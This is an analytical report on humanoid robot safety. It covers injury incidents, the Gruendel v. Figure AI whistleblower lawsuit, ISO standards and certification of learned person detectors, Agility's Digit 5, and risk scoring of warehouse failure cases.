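The March 2026 incident in Shaanxi Province, China, is poorly documented. *Why Humanoid Robots Are Crashing Into Humans and What Must Change*, an article by Dom Alberto on a Brazilian website, describes a Unitree G1 that swung its arm into a child's face during a dance routine at a festival. The article is a weak source for news from China. A G1 is about 1.3 m tall, so its outstretched arm is roughly level with a young child's face. The contact limits discussed earlier come from tests on adults, so they offer little guidance here.

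Nobody appears to have published an investigation of the cause, and several different errors would look the same on video. A robot that replays a fixed dance may have no person detector. If this one had none, the organisers made an operator error by letting a child stand within its reach. If it had one, it could have missed the child (a perception error) or detected the child and carried on (a reasoning error). Its arm could also have swung wider than planned (a control error).

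In a similar accident, a humanoid kicked a child during a martial arts show at an amusement park in Xinjiang, China. Kikar HaShabbat's *הוול סטריט ג'ורנל*, an Israeli news report, cites official statements that the child was not badly hurt and that the show stopped at once. Dom Alberto describes what seems to be the same kick and writes that the robot kept dancing as the boy fell. Both accounts can be true if staff ended the show a moment later. If the robot kept dancing, its routine had no effective way to stop on contact, and it could have kicked someone again.

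*Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026), an entry in an incident database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes two more cases. A humanoid collided with and injured an elderly spectator in Chengdu, and an XPeng robot fell on stage in Shenzhen. The entry gives malfunctions as the cause, but software generated its summary, and "malfunction" could mean any of the three kinds of robot error.

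In a widely shared video from 2025, a full-size Unitree humanoid hangs from a support and flails its arms and legs close to its technicians. The cause is unconfirmed, but the robot's balance software may have been running while its feet were off the floor. The software would then command a correction, detect no improvement and command a stronger one. That would be a control error, and also an operator error if the technicians started the balance program at the wrong time. Dom Alberto also mentions a G1 that kicked its handler in the torso during a test in late 2025, and blames a timing error.

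As far as is known, two later cases involved damage to robots. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in August 2026, a Chinese robot training for a competition ran into a wall, fell on its back and threw out a shower of sparks. As the sparks suggest, a damaged battery or cable could burn someone who comes to help, a hazard that calculations of fall energy leave out. Unitree's H2-X reportedly also fell in October 2026.

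| Incident | Reported harm to people | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean packaging plant, 2023 | One death | Operator error suspected |
| Tesla arm, 2021 | Cuts | Operator error, if press accounts are right |
| G1 dance in Shaanxi, 2026 | Child struck in the face | Unknown |
| Martial arts show in Xinjiang | Child kicked, not badly hurt | Unknown |
| Spectator in Chengdu | Injury of unstated severity | Unknown |
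| XPeng robot on stage | None known | Unknown, visible as a loss of balance |
| Unitree robot on a support, 2025 | None known | Unknown, possibly control or operator error |
| G1 and its handler, 2025 | Handler kicked | Control error, on weak evidence |
| Robot that hit a wall, 2026 | None known | Unknown |
| Unitree H2-X, 2026 | None known | Unknown, visible as a loss of balance |

The table lists the falls as unknown because a perception error can also cause a loss of balance, as in the earlier example of the worker mistaken for a pillar.

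### The makers' statement and what incidents can show

Humanoid makers told the Wall Street Journal that they knew of no one whom a humanoid had seriously hurt or killed, according to the text Mint republished. Humanoid Guide's *Humanoid safety risks draw scrutiny as robots get heavier* dates the article to 4 July 2026. None of the incidents described here contradicts the makers' statement outright, though it is unclear how serious the Chengdu injury was. The August and October cases came later, but neither is known to have hurt anyone.

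The statement covers only what makers have heard about. A customer may not tell the maker about every injury, and someone hurt at a show may complain to the organiser instead. If makers heard of only one serious injury in five, there would be about a 5% chance (0.8¹³) that 13 had occurred without their hearing of any. They would be much more likely to hear of a death, so the statement is stronger evidence about deaths than about broken bones.

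A single incident can prove that a failure is possible. If a humanoid has kicked a child at a show, then neither its design nor its operators' precautions rule that out. One such case is enough to justify a wider barrier and to make a buyer ask whether the robot stops on contact.

Estimating how often a failure happens requires the robots' total operating hours as well as the number of incidents. Suppose ten of the roughly 18,000 humanoids shipped in China in 2025 each struck someone once. If each of the 18,000 had run for 50 hours, the rate would be one strike per 90,000 hours. If each had run for 1,000 hours, it would be one per 1.8 million hours.

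The number of incidents is uncertain too, because audiences film shows and share the mishaps, while a near miss in a factory may have two witnesses and no camera. The risks also differ. Shows put fast kicks and spins close to untrained spectators, some of them children. A robot that moves totes shouldn't need to make those movements, but it works for many more hours, carries loads and may have people beside it who have stopped paying attention.

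Mint also mentions a humanoid that danced out of control in a restaurant. Kikar HaShabbat reports that this happened at a Haidilao restaurant in California, where the robot hit a table and threw dishes and food towards diners. A restaurant is a workplace, so the setting is closer to a warehouse than a stage show is. It is unclear whether the robot lost track of the table or carried out the wrong movement.

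### The claims in Gruendel v. Figure AI

The most detailed claims about dangerous humanoids in a workplace come from Robert Gruendel, Figure AI's former head of product safety. He sued the company in the US District Court for the Northern District of California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He argues that Figure fired him for raising safety concerns. His complaint mostly concerns Figure 02, the model that handled sheet metal at BMW.

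Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes the complaint, in which Gruendel alleges that in his first week he found no formal safety procedures, no incident-reporting system and no process for assessing the robots' risks. In July 2025, he ran impact tests in which the robot allegedly moved at "super-human speed" and struck with 20 times the force at which pain begins. He calculated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull.

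The claim about pain is physically plausible. In the two-mass collision model used earlier, the peak force is the impact speed multiplied by √(k × m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H)). For the forehead, engineers commonly quote a pain limit of 130 newtons, a stiffness of 150,000 newtons per metre and a head mass of 4.4 kg. With these values, an arm with an effective mass of 5 kg would reach 2,600 newtons, 20 times the limit, at about 4.4 m/s, which is slower than a fast human punch.

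This calculation does not confirm the measurement. Pain limits differ between body regions, so 20 times the 280 newtons used earlier for the chest would be 5,600 newtons, more than twice as much. The skull comparison also depends on where the blow lands and on the shape of the striking part. To check the measurement, an independent engineer would need the test data, the measuring device and the robot's settings, and would especially need to know whether the robot could reach the tested speed in normal use.

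Gruendel also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, leaving a gash about 6 mm deep in the stainless-steel door and narrowly missing an employee standing next to it. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025) adds that, according to the complaint, a robot came within two feet (61 cm) of kicking a person in the head. These accounts of the complaint describe near misses but no injury, so they are compatible with the makers' statement. The cause of both movements is unknown. A damaged door would be evidence of the blow, but it would not show whether the robot misjudged its surroundings or lost control of its arm.

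The alleged lack of incident reporting may matter more than either near miss. Gruendel feared that other near misses were happening and that Figure had no system to track them. If he is right, the company could not have known how often its robots endangered staff, and its silence about near misses would not show that they were rare. It would probably still have learned of serious injuries through hospital visits or insurance claims.

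Mike Kalil reports further claims that employees stood near the robots without the required barriers, training or reliable emergency-stop controls. Figure also allegedly dropped an emergency stop's certification and removed a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked its appearance. An emergency stop helps only if someone presses it in time, which is difficult when a punch lasts a fraction of a second. Keeping people out of reach would have protected them better, and Gruendel says he asked Figure to do that immediately.

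### Figure's denial and the state of the case

Figure rejects the allegations. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would "thoroughly discredit" his "falsehoods" in court. According to the complaint, Figure cited a change in business direction when it dismissed him on 2 September 2025. Gruendel also says that Figure had praised his work and raised his salary by $10,000 only weeks before. If documents confirm this, they would weaken Figure's claim of poor performance, but they would not show how hard the robot hits.

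On 30 June 2025, Gruendel praised Figure's "safety-forward approach" on LinkedIn and wrote that he believed its lithium-ion battery was the safest in any humanoid on the market. Figure could cite the post against his later claims, but it is weak evidence because it was about the battery and he says the impact tests took place in July. An employee may also praise his company in public while objecting to its decisions in private.

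DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary, sets out three grounds for whistleblower claims under Californian law. One statute protects employees who disclose what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. Another protects employees who complain internally about working conditions, and presumes retaliation if they are dismissed within 90 days of complaining, though the employer can rebut this. The third ground is wrongful termination in violation of public policy.

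Gruendel could therefore win without proving that the robot can fracture a skull, if the court finds that he reasonably believed his warnings and lost his job because of them. Figure could win even if the force measurements are accurate, by proving that it dismissed him for another reason. Anyone using a verdict for either side as evidence about the robot would need to read it carefully.

Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* reports that Gruendel seeks damages and a jury trial. His lawyer, Robert Ottinger, said the case may be among the first whistleblower cases about humanoid safety. Figure had not filed a response when the first reports appeared in November 2025, and no public ruling on the allegations appears to have followed. A trial could make the impact-test data and internal messages public, so that other engineers could check them, but the data may stay private if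 the two sides settle first.

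## What standards and certification demand as proof

No published international standard covers the hazards of a humanoid that walks and balances. A maker can obtain certificates for a controller, a processor or an emergency stop, but these mainly concern faults in the equipment. They do not show how often the robot will fail to detect a worker.

### What ISO 10218 covers

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers building it into a workplace. The 2025 edition took nearly eight years to write, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The new edition makes the functional safety requirements more explicit, adds cybersecurity requirements where they affect safety, and incorporates the rules for collaborative robots from ISO/TS 15066.

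ISO 10218 seems to cover only part of a humanoid. Hartmann and colleagues report that it excludes mobile platforms. But according to Akshay Chalana, a reader commenting on The Robot Report's article, the previous edition excluded any robot on a mobile platform, while the new one excludes only the hazards of its mobility. A notice from MTA, a British manufacturing trade body, supports his reading. It reproduces the official proposal for a new standard, which describes ISO 10218 as covering industrial robots and their integration but not the risks of mobility.

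On that interpretation, ISO 10218 applies when a humanoid's gripper crushes a worker's hand against a shelf, but not when the same robot falls on her. Some accidents would involve both handling an object and falling, such as when a heavy tote pulls the robot off balance during a lift.

Two related standards do not cover industrial humanoid robots that balance actively. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes machines that balance actively, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not address industrial workplaces.

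### What ISO 25785-1 would add

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. ISO says it covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They may have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels, and any number of arms. The draft covers intended use and misuse the maker could reasonably foresee. Reaching in to free a jammed tote should count as foreseeable, since many of the deaths in Layne's study happened during this kind of work.

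Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, explained in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) that the draft's definition depends on balance because the industry cannot easily agree on what a humanoid is. A humanoid on a stable wheeled base therefore falls outside the draft. ISO has a separate working draft for other industrial mobile robots, so the legged and wheeled versions of HMND 01 would probably come under different standards.

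The draft also leaves out freezers, explosive atmospheres, dangerous loads such as acids, and robots whose speed and direction an operator controls entirely. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it does not cover festivals, amusement parks or restaurants, where several of the filmed mishaps took place.

Part 1 covers only the robot. ISO plans a Part 2 for applications, which would be the natural place for rules on aisle width or on workers kneeling beside a running robot. A manufacturer could therefore meet Part 1 while its customer still had no matching standard for the warehouse.

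A committee draft is a text that experts are still revising, so it is not yet a standard in force. ISO approved the project in May 2025 and had begun consulting its committee on the draft by June 2026. In September, the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid reported that the draft was still under committee review and that 89 member countries would vote on it later. Franklin expects publication around May 2028, after 36 months of work by more than 120 experts from 17 countries, and calls this fast for a standard. A parallel European project began in January 2026, according to the German standards institute DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*.

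The experts must also decide how much to prescribe. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, favours defining safe outcomes and letting makers choose how to achieve them. Requiring every robot to carry a safety-rated laser scanner would be easy to check but could exclude a better sensor. If the rule is instead that the robot must never endanger a person, makers have room for new designs, but inspectors need a way to judge whether a learned detector meets it.

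Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety, fewer addressed standardisation, and work on standards lagged behind the technology.

### How engineers show that a stop will work

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system responding correctly, for example by stopping an arm when someone opens a gate. Engineers start with a fault analysis, listing how each component can fail and whether each failure would be dangerous. For example, a relay can stick open, which stops the robot needlessly, or stick closed, which can prevent a stop.

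Developers add self-tests and duplicate channels so that a single fault cannot disable the safety function. They then test the system by causing faults on purpose, such as cutting a sensor cable to check that the robot stops.

Suppose one channel of a stop circuit fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours. Self-tests catch 90% of these failures and stop the robot safely, which leaves one undetected failure in a million hours. With a second, identical channel, the stop is lost only if both fail. Ding and colleagues assume that 10% of undetected failures affect both channels at once, which would disable the stop about once in 10 million hours. Separate failures of the two channels add only about 7% to that rate if technicians check both once a year. The combined rate is at the strict end of performance level d.

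Programming mistakes need a different method because software does not wear out. Developers write down what the program must do, trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and test that code. They can test a requirement such as "stop when something breaks the light beam" this way.

A requirement to detect every person is hard to test because nobody can list every posture, piece of clothing and partial view it covers. Fault analysis does not help much either, since a robot can miss a person even when no component is faulty.

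Duplicating a learned detector does not solve the problem, because two copies that receive the same image make the same mistake. The share of misses common to both channels therefore rises from the assumed 10% to 100%. A self-test that confirms the processor is calculating correctly cannot show whether the detector has missed someone in an aisle.

Updates also create difficulty, because evidence about a detector before retraining is weak evidence about it afterwards. Retraining it to find people lying down changes values throughout the network and could make it worse at finding people who crouch. With ordinary code, a developer who corrects a line can usually work out which functions depend on it.

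### Ways to certify a robot that uses a learned detector

One option is to leave the final decision to a simpler monitor that does not have to recognise people. Mantis Robotics (2026) reports that the testing company SGS Fimko certified its MR-1 arm, which works without fences, to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1, with every safety function at level d. The arm detects moving objects within its range and adjusts its speed, apparently using such a monitor.

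The MR-1 has a reach of 90 cm and cannot fall over if it is properly bolted down. A humanoid could use the same kind of distance sensing, but it would need an exception for the tote it is about to lift. If learned software decides what counts as a tote, it could wrongly apply the exception to a worker's arm.

Statistical testing counts the detector's misses without examining how the detector works. As calculated earlier, showing a rate below one miss in ten million encounters takes about 30 million encounters without a miss. One miss during the test raises the requirement to about 47 million, and testing may have to start again if the detector is retrained.

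A second sensor appears to shorten the test. If a laser scanner catches 99% of the people the detector misses, the detector can be allowed to miss one person in 100,000. Showing that the detector meets this limit takes 300,000 encounters without a miss. The fleet of 150 robots in the earlier examples would have that many encounters in about 12 days.

But someone also has to show that the scanner catches 99% of the people the detector misses. By the rule of three, this takes about 300 such misses, with the scanner catching the person every time. If the detector misses one person in 100,000, the fleet would need 30 million encounters to collect them, as many as before. Engineers therefore have to either stage difficult cases, with people lying down, kneeling or half hidden, or argue from how the sensors work that their errors are unrelated. Staged tests are much faster, but they cover only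 situations someone has thought of.

Restricting the robot's operating area lowers the requirement on the detector because the robot encounters fewer people. If people enter its aisle once every ten hours instead of ten times an hour, the detector can miss a share of them 100 times as large and still have the same number of misses per year. But the operator gives up some of the flexibility that made a humanoid attractive.

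In an example from NVIDIA, cameras supervise a loading area while an automated forklift loads a trailer. The system mutes the forklift's onboard safety functions as long as the cameras detect nobody in the area, and switches them back on when someone steps in. The testing company TÜV Rheinland inspected the safety concept, which is a more limited check than certifying a working installation.

The trailer system still depends on the cameras detecting the worker. Its software forwards only events that reach a high confidence threshold and discards those that arrive too late. Both rules prevent decisions based on bad data, but they could leave the forklift's safety functions off after a worker has stepped in. A monitor switches the functions back on when something blocks a camera, the connection drops or the images are unfamiliar. The monitor may not react if the images are clear and the detector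 misses the worker.

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are also working on AI in safety functions. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives guidance but sets no requirements that a robot can pass or fail. When NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics in June 2026, it described a more formal document, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, as "upcoming". NVIDIA also says it holds the convenorship of TS 22440, which means a company that sells AI safety hardware is helping to lead work on the rules for it. Suppliers often have the necessary expertise, but buyers also need independent reviewers.

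### Digit 5 as a test case

Agility Robotics announced Digit 5 on 15 September 2026 in *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*. The company says the robot uses AI algorithms and several sensor technologies to monitor continuously for people, and that it moves around them, stops or sits down depending on where they are. It uses sounds and lights or other visual signals to show people nearby what it is about to do.

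Detecting people is the hardest part to certify, and Agility has published few details about how its robot does it. Pras Velagapudi, the company's chief technology officer, would say only that the robot has several types of vision-based sensors, according to TecnoAndroid. A safety assessor would need to know which sensors they are and how often they miss the same person at the same time.

By avoiding people or stopping, the robot can respond more gradually than a machine that shuts down whenever someone comes near. Velagapudi contrasts this with a robot that switches off abruptly and needs a restart. Fewer abrupt stops should make people less tempted to disable the sensors. But each additional response needs its own proof, because a robot that steps aside for one worker could move into another's path.

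The robot sits down when someone comes very close. This is probably too slow for someone who steps suddenly round a corner, as calculated earlier, but it suits a worker who stays nearby, for example to change a pallet. Agility has not said how long sitting down takes.

Agility Robotics also describes an independent safety controller that oversees the response when the robot detects someone at an unsafe distance. Like the safety filters discussed earlier, the controller can prevent a dangerous movement by the task software but cannot respond to a worker the detection system has missed. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reports that an earlier version of Digit already had a safety controller at level d, yet Agility still kept that robot behind barriers.

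The detection software runs on IGX Thor, NVIDIA's computer for industrial machines. One section of the chip has its own power supply and clock and is physically isolated from the main AI processor. NVIDIA calls this section "SIL 3 capable", meaning engineers can use it in a safety function with a dangerous hardware failure rate of at most one per 10 million hours. Like other hardware ratings, it does not cover missed detections.

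Halos Core, the operating software of NVIDIA's Halos safety system, can keep AI programs and safety-critical programs in separate partitions, so a crash in one does not stop the other. NVIDIA offers robot makers early access to Halos Core, which it says is certified to automotive safety standards.

NVIDIA also runs an accredited inspection laboratory, which checks whether customers have integrated the Halos components correctly. According to NVIDIA (2026), the laboratory helps partners prepare for third-party certification. Agility is using it to inspect Digit's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity, but another body must issue the final certificate. The inspection can find integration mistakes, but because NVIDIA supplies the computer, it is not independent evidence that NVIDIA's approach is sufficient.

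| Item | Claim | Outside check | Still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Digit | Passed a field evaluation on a customer's production line | Independent evaluation | Digit 5 needs its own evidence |
| Digit 5's detection of people | Monitors continuously with AI and several sensors | None announced | NVIDIA inspection, then third-party certification |
| Digit 5's safety controller | Responds instantly when someone is too close | None announced | Third-party certification |
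| IGX Thor and Halos Core | Ready for use in safety systems | TÜV assessments and automotive certification, according to NVIDIA | Assessment as part of the complete robot |
| Digit 5's CE mark | Agility expects it | None announced | Conformity assessment before sale in the EU |

Agility's strongest outside evidence is the field evaluation, but it concerns an older robot. The company's announcement links the evaluation to OSHA-administered standards, and a November 2025 post on its blog calls the inspection "OSHA-Recognized". The phrase probably refers to a private laboratory that OSHA recognises, since OSHA does not certify products. Digit worked behind barriers at the time, so the result is little evidence of how well it detects people in a shared aisle.

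Agility's schedule has also slipped. In March 2026, the company said it was on track to deliver the first cooperatively safe humanoid that year. It now plans early access in the first half of 2027 and general availability by the end of that year. In an interview with McKinsey, Agility's chief executive said of cooperative safety that "we have solved it", while Velagapudi says the company is still building its safety case. A delay to complete the safety case would be reassuring, but until an outside body publishes its findings, "cooperatively safe" remains Agility's description of its own design.

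### Legal duties in the EU and the United States

Standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. Franklin notes that companies have little choice in practice once customers or regulators demand certification. A buyer could require ISO 25785-1 in a contract after 2028, but someone who buys a Digit 5 in 2027 will have to decide what to accept instead of the standard.

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027. Agility Robotics lists it in *Built for the Real World* among the rules that affect its robots. For many machines, the maker assesses the design itself, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. In those cases, the mark is the maker's legal claim that the machine meets the requirements, not a certificate from a testing laboratory.

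The regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have fully or partially "self-evolving" behaviour. A detector that keeps learning in the warehouse easily fits this description. It is less clear whether the rule covers a detector that learned from examples but stopped changing before delivery. If it doesn't, the maker might be able to assess that detector without an outside body, even though the usual methods of proof suit it badly. A buyer should therefore ask who assessed the detector as well as whether the robot has a CE mark.

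The EU's AI Act may add duties for AI that carries out safety functions, but the EU has postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so the Machinery Regulation is the more immediate concern for a robot going on sale in 2027.

In the United States, the main duty falls on the employer. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. A supplier's certificate can help a warehouse operator show that it took care, but it does not transfer this duty to the supplier. The lack of a humanoid standard is a weak defence, because makers and engineers have warned about falls for years and an operator would struggle to argue that nobody recognised the hazard.

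American and Canadian guidance may arrive separately from the ISO standard. Agility is a project leader for ANSI/A3 TR R15.108, a technical report on industrial robots that balance actively. The report could help employers before 2028, but it would not have the force of a standard.

### Whether to keep the fences until standards exist

In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expects humanoids to leave their cages within 18 months, while the safety standards are far from ready. Counted from October 2026, that is April 2028, one month before the target date for ISO 25785-1. Even if both schedules hold, customers will receive the first robots meant to work outside fences before the standard is ready.

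The case for keeping fences is that workers should not bear the risk while makers gather evidence. A fence protects workers even when the detector fails unexpectedly. Agility itself fenced off every earlier version of its Digit robot. Claims Journal describes legged humanoids as more unpredictable near people, and a bigger safety risk, than comparable wheeled machines.

The opposing argument is that fenced robots meet too few people to reveal those failures. Erikk Cass of the AI data company iMerit, cited by Koetsier, argues that robots need to learn continuously from unexpected situations, as self-driving cars have. He estimates that humanoids are about a decade behind cars in the data systems this requires. His company has an interest in selling such systems, and his examples come mainly from homes. His estimate could equally support keeping the fences, because if a maker cannot yet learn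 from its robots' failures, removing them would put workers at risk without producing much evidence.

Velagapudi argues, more practically, that a physical cage does not suit a robot that moves along aisles where people work. This is a good reason to want robots that work without fences, but it is not evidence that they are safe.

A robot can gather much of the necessary experience while still behind a fence, by running its new detector as people walk past outside. Staff can compare the results with a ceiling camera, and the fence keeps people safe when the detector misses them. A fleet of 150 robots doing this from October 2026 to May 2028, with ten people passing each robot every hour, would record about 14 million encounters. That is less than half of the 30 million needed for the earlier target, but more than enough to expose a detector that misses one person in 100,000.

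Fenced trials cannot show how workers will behave once the fence is gone. People may crouch beside the robot, crowd it, or stop watching it after a few weeks. Some trials must therefore run without fences, but they can start with slow robots, wide aisles and trained staff. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Agility is also working with FORT Robotics on a handheld stop control and sensors outside the robot. The sensors could detect a worker the robot misses, but the handheld control helps only if its holder notices the danger in time.

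## Risk assessment of the main failure cases

No standard yet covers a balancing robot in an open aisle, so warehouse operators who remove their fences must decide for themselves which failures to guard against first. Under one common scoring method, the most urgent failure in a fenced pilot is the robot restarting while a worker is reaching in, and without fences it is the robot failing to detect someone in time. Each scores only one point higher than the next case, and engineers assign the points by judgement.

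### How engineers score a risk

ISO 12100, the general standard for machine risk assessment, treats risk as a combination of how severe an injury could be and how probable it is. The probability depends on how often people come near the hazard, how likely a hazardous event is, and whether people can avoid or limit the harm.

The 2010 edition of the standard is still in force. Certifico (2026), an Italian technical publisher, reports that a vote on a second draft revision failed in late 2025 and that voting on a third closed on 15 September 2026. It warns that the EU's Machinery Regulation may start to apply in January 2027 without a matching edition.

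ISO 12100 leaves the scoring method open. Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2024), an unchanged adoption of ISO's practical guide from 2012, describes several. One of them uses these scales:

| Element | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 1: first aid is enough | 4: irreversible injury, with a return to work very difficult or impossible |
| Frequency of exposure | 2: less than once a year | 5: at least once a day |
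| Probability of the event | 1: negligible | 5: very high |
| Avoidance | 1: likely | 5: impossible |

The scores for frequency, probability and avoidance add up to a "class" of at most 15. A matrix then combines class and severity into a low, medium or high risk rating. The frequency score may be reduced by one point if an exposure lasts less than 10 minutes, unless it happens at least once an hour.

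Severity should reflect the worst injury that can realistically happen. A small cut can kill if it becomes infected, so scoring the worst conceivable outcome would give almost every hazard a severity score of 4.

### Why the scores are judgements

The Bureau of Indian Standards warns that different teams may reach different results when they assess risk in similar situations, and that numbers can give a false impression of accuracy. It holds that the benefit of risk assessment comes from the discipline of working through every hazard.

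A simpler matrix from the same guide rates a catastrophic injury as a high risk if it is "likely" and a medium risk if it is "unlikely". The guide defines "likely" as "can occur" and "unlikely" as "not likely to occur". A detector that misses one person in 10,000 fits both definitions, so a catastrophic injury caused by a miss could be rated as either a high or a medium risk.

The score also depends on whether the team assesses one robot or the whole fleet. Suppose a laser scanner catches 99% of the people this detector misses. At ten encounters an hour, one robot then misses someone about once in 100,000 hours, or once in 17 years if it runs 6,000 hours a year. An engineer would call that rare, but the fleet of 150 robots in the earlier examples would miss about nine people a year, which an engineer would call likely.

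The frequency scale is also coarse. Ten encounters an hour score 5 and one short visit every eight hours scores 4, although the first is 80 times as frequent. The scores can help rank hazards within one workplace, but they don't reflect most of the extra risk from removing a fence.

The lack of any serious injury known to makers also doesn't justify giving humanoids low scores. The second draft revision of ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025) states that few or no accidents are not a reason to presume a low risk.

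Sound judgement requires experienced people, who are scarce. In a safety compliance survey by the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA (2025), 60% of participants reported gaps in staff and knowledge.

Learned models make risk assessment harder. AI Standards Hub's *Safety of machinery* (2021) summarises ISO's guidance on machine learning in risk assessment, which covers systems designed to act within specific limits and excludes those designed to act beyond them with unpredictable effects. A person detector fits the guidance fairly well. It is harder to tell whether the guidance covers a vision-language-action (VLA) model that generates new movements, unless a separate safety controller limits what the robot can do.

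### Eight failure cases

The ratings of evidence in this table are also judgements, based on the tests, experiments and records described in the earlier sections.

| Error | Path to injury | Effect on trust | Main safeguard | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person missed or seen late | The robot walks into her or hits her with a tote | Often none, if nobody notices the near miss | A second, different sensor and a lower speed | Strong that detectors miss people, none on injury rates |
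| Fall, or a stop that topples the robot | The robot lands on someone beside it | Probably a sharp loss, but untested | A stable base, or more distance | Good calculations and fall tests, no injury tests |
| Sudden uncontrolled limb movement | An arm or leg strikes someone within reach | Probably a sharp loss, but untested | Limits on joint speed and force | Weak: videos and unproven claims |
| Person or hand taken for an object | The gripper crushes a hand | May not fall, because the robot moves smoothly | Limited grip force and touch sensors | Weak: plausible, but no confirmed case |
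| Dropped load | A tote hits a foot or a crouching worker | Falls after a failed grip, recovers after success | Routes that keep loads away from people | Good that grips fail, little on injuries |
| Restart while a worker is reaching in | The robot strikes or crushes her | Familiarity may lead workers to skip the shutdown | Lockout, and restarting only with a full view | Strong for industrial robots, indirect for humanoids |
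| Misread instruction or gesture | The robot keeps moving when a worker expects it to stop | She relies on a command that does not work | A stop button independent of the learned model | Moderate from simulation, none from workplaces |
| Needless stops | Workers bypass the sensor, and the robot later fails to stop | Annoyance, or too much faith in the stops | Fewer false alarms and a quick restart | Moderate on people's behaviour, no humanoid records |

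Prather and Keller list crowded aisles among the top risks for humanoids in warehouses, but they consider most warehouse risks manageable if operators apply existing standards. That seems optimistic for falls, because ISO 10218 does not cover the hazards of a robot's mobility.

A robot can plan for the possibility that it will drop its load. *Failing Gracefully* (2026), which deals with household robots, treats the robot's body, the object it carries and the object's contents as separate hazards. A warehouse robot that planned this way could take a longer route to avoid carrying a full tote past a crouching worker, but only if it detected her first.

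A robot may mistake a worker's raised palm, meant to stop it, for a request to hand her the tote. She has stopped walking and is watching the robot, so she has a better chance of stepping away than someone with her back turned. But she may also be more willing to stand in the robot's path because it is meant to obey gestures.

Needless stops cause harm only later, after someone disables the sensor or raises its threshold. The draft revision of ISO 12100 requires engineers to consider what might tempt people to defeat a safeguard, such as slower production or a device that is hard to use.

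### A restart while a worker is reaching in

In one hypothetical case, a legged humanoid about the size of Digit 5 moves totes inside a work cell. The robot drops one, and a worker opens the gate and goes in to pick it up. A colleague who cannot see her behind a shelf closes the gate and restarts the robot.

- **Severity, 4.** The robot can crush or strike her, and many of the deaths in Layne's study happened in this kind of situation.
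- **Frequency, 4.** In the earlier example, the robot failed 1.2 times an hour and one failure in ten needed a person. That means a visit about every eight hours, which would score 5, but the visit takes less than 10 minutes.
- **Probability, 4.** The event takes only an ordinary human mistake, and workers in a hurry make such mistakes.
- **Avoidance, 5.** She is within arm's reach and does not expect the robot to move.

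The class is 4 + 4 + 5 = 13. Raising the grasp success rate from 98% to 99.8% would cut exposure by 90%, with someone entering the cell about every five days. This would lower the frequency score to 3 and the class by only one point, to 12.

Lockout reduces the risk more. If the robot sits down and the worker switches off its power and takes the key in with her, her colleague cannot restart it by mistake. The probability then falls to about 2 and the class to 11, or to 10 with better grasping as well. The severity stays at 4, because a worker who skips the lockout faces the same robot as before.

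### A person the robot fails to detect

Now suppose the same robot works in an open aisle where ten people pass it every hour. One of them kneels at a shelf with her back to the robot, and the detector misses her.

- **Severity, 4.** The robot can knock her over or fall on her, and either could cause a severe head injury.
- **Frequency, 5.** People pass more than once an hour, so the short duration of each encounter does not lower the score.
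- **Probability, 4.** At the earlier rate of one miss in 10,000 encounters, each robot would miss someone about six times a year.
- **Avoidance, 5.** She cannot see the robot coming.

The class is 14. As in the scanner example, an independent second sensor could lower the probability to 2 for a single robot, and so the class to 12.

Lower speed can also reduce the severity. At 0.25 metres per second, a 129 kg robot stays within the illustrative force limit for the chest, even if it walks into someone with its whole mass. Another scoring method in the guide treats harm as avoidable below that speed, but only if the worker knows the risk, notices the danger and can react. The kneeling worker cannot react, so her avoidance score remains 5. If the robot fell, it could also still land on her.

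Making the detector more sensitive would reduce misses but cause more stops. Each stop could make a legged robot fall, and Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that a fall after a power cut may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. Engineers therefore have to rescore the risks of falls and needless stops whenever they change the detector.

### Two rankings

In the fenced pilot, opening the gate stops the robot, but technicians sometimes need to keep it powered while they look for a fault. Without the fence, every stop for a person depends on a learned detector. The scores below use the same method for all eight cases. Each sum lists frequency, probability and avoidance in that order. The ranking puts the more severe cases first, then sorts by class.

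| Case | Severity | Class, fenced | Rank, fenced | Class, no fence | Rank, no fence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart while reaching in | 4 | 4 + 4 + 5 = 13 | 1 | 4 + 4 + 5 = 13 | 2= |
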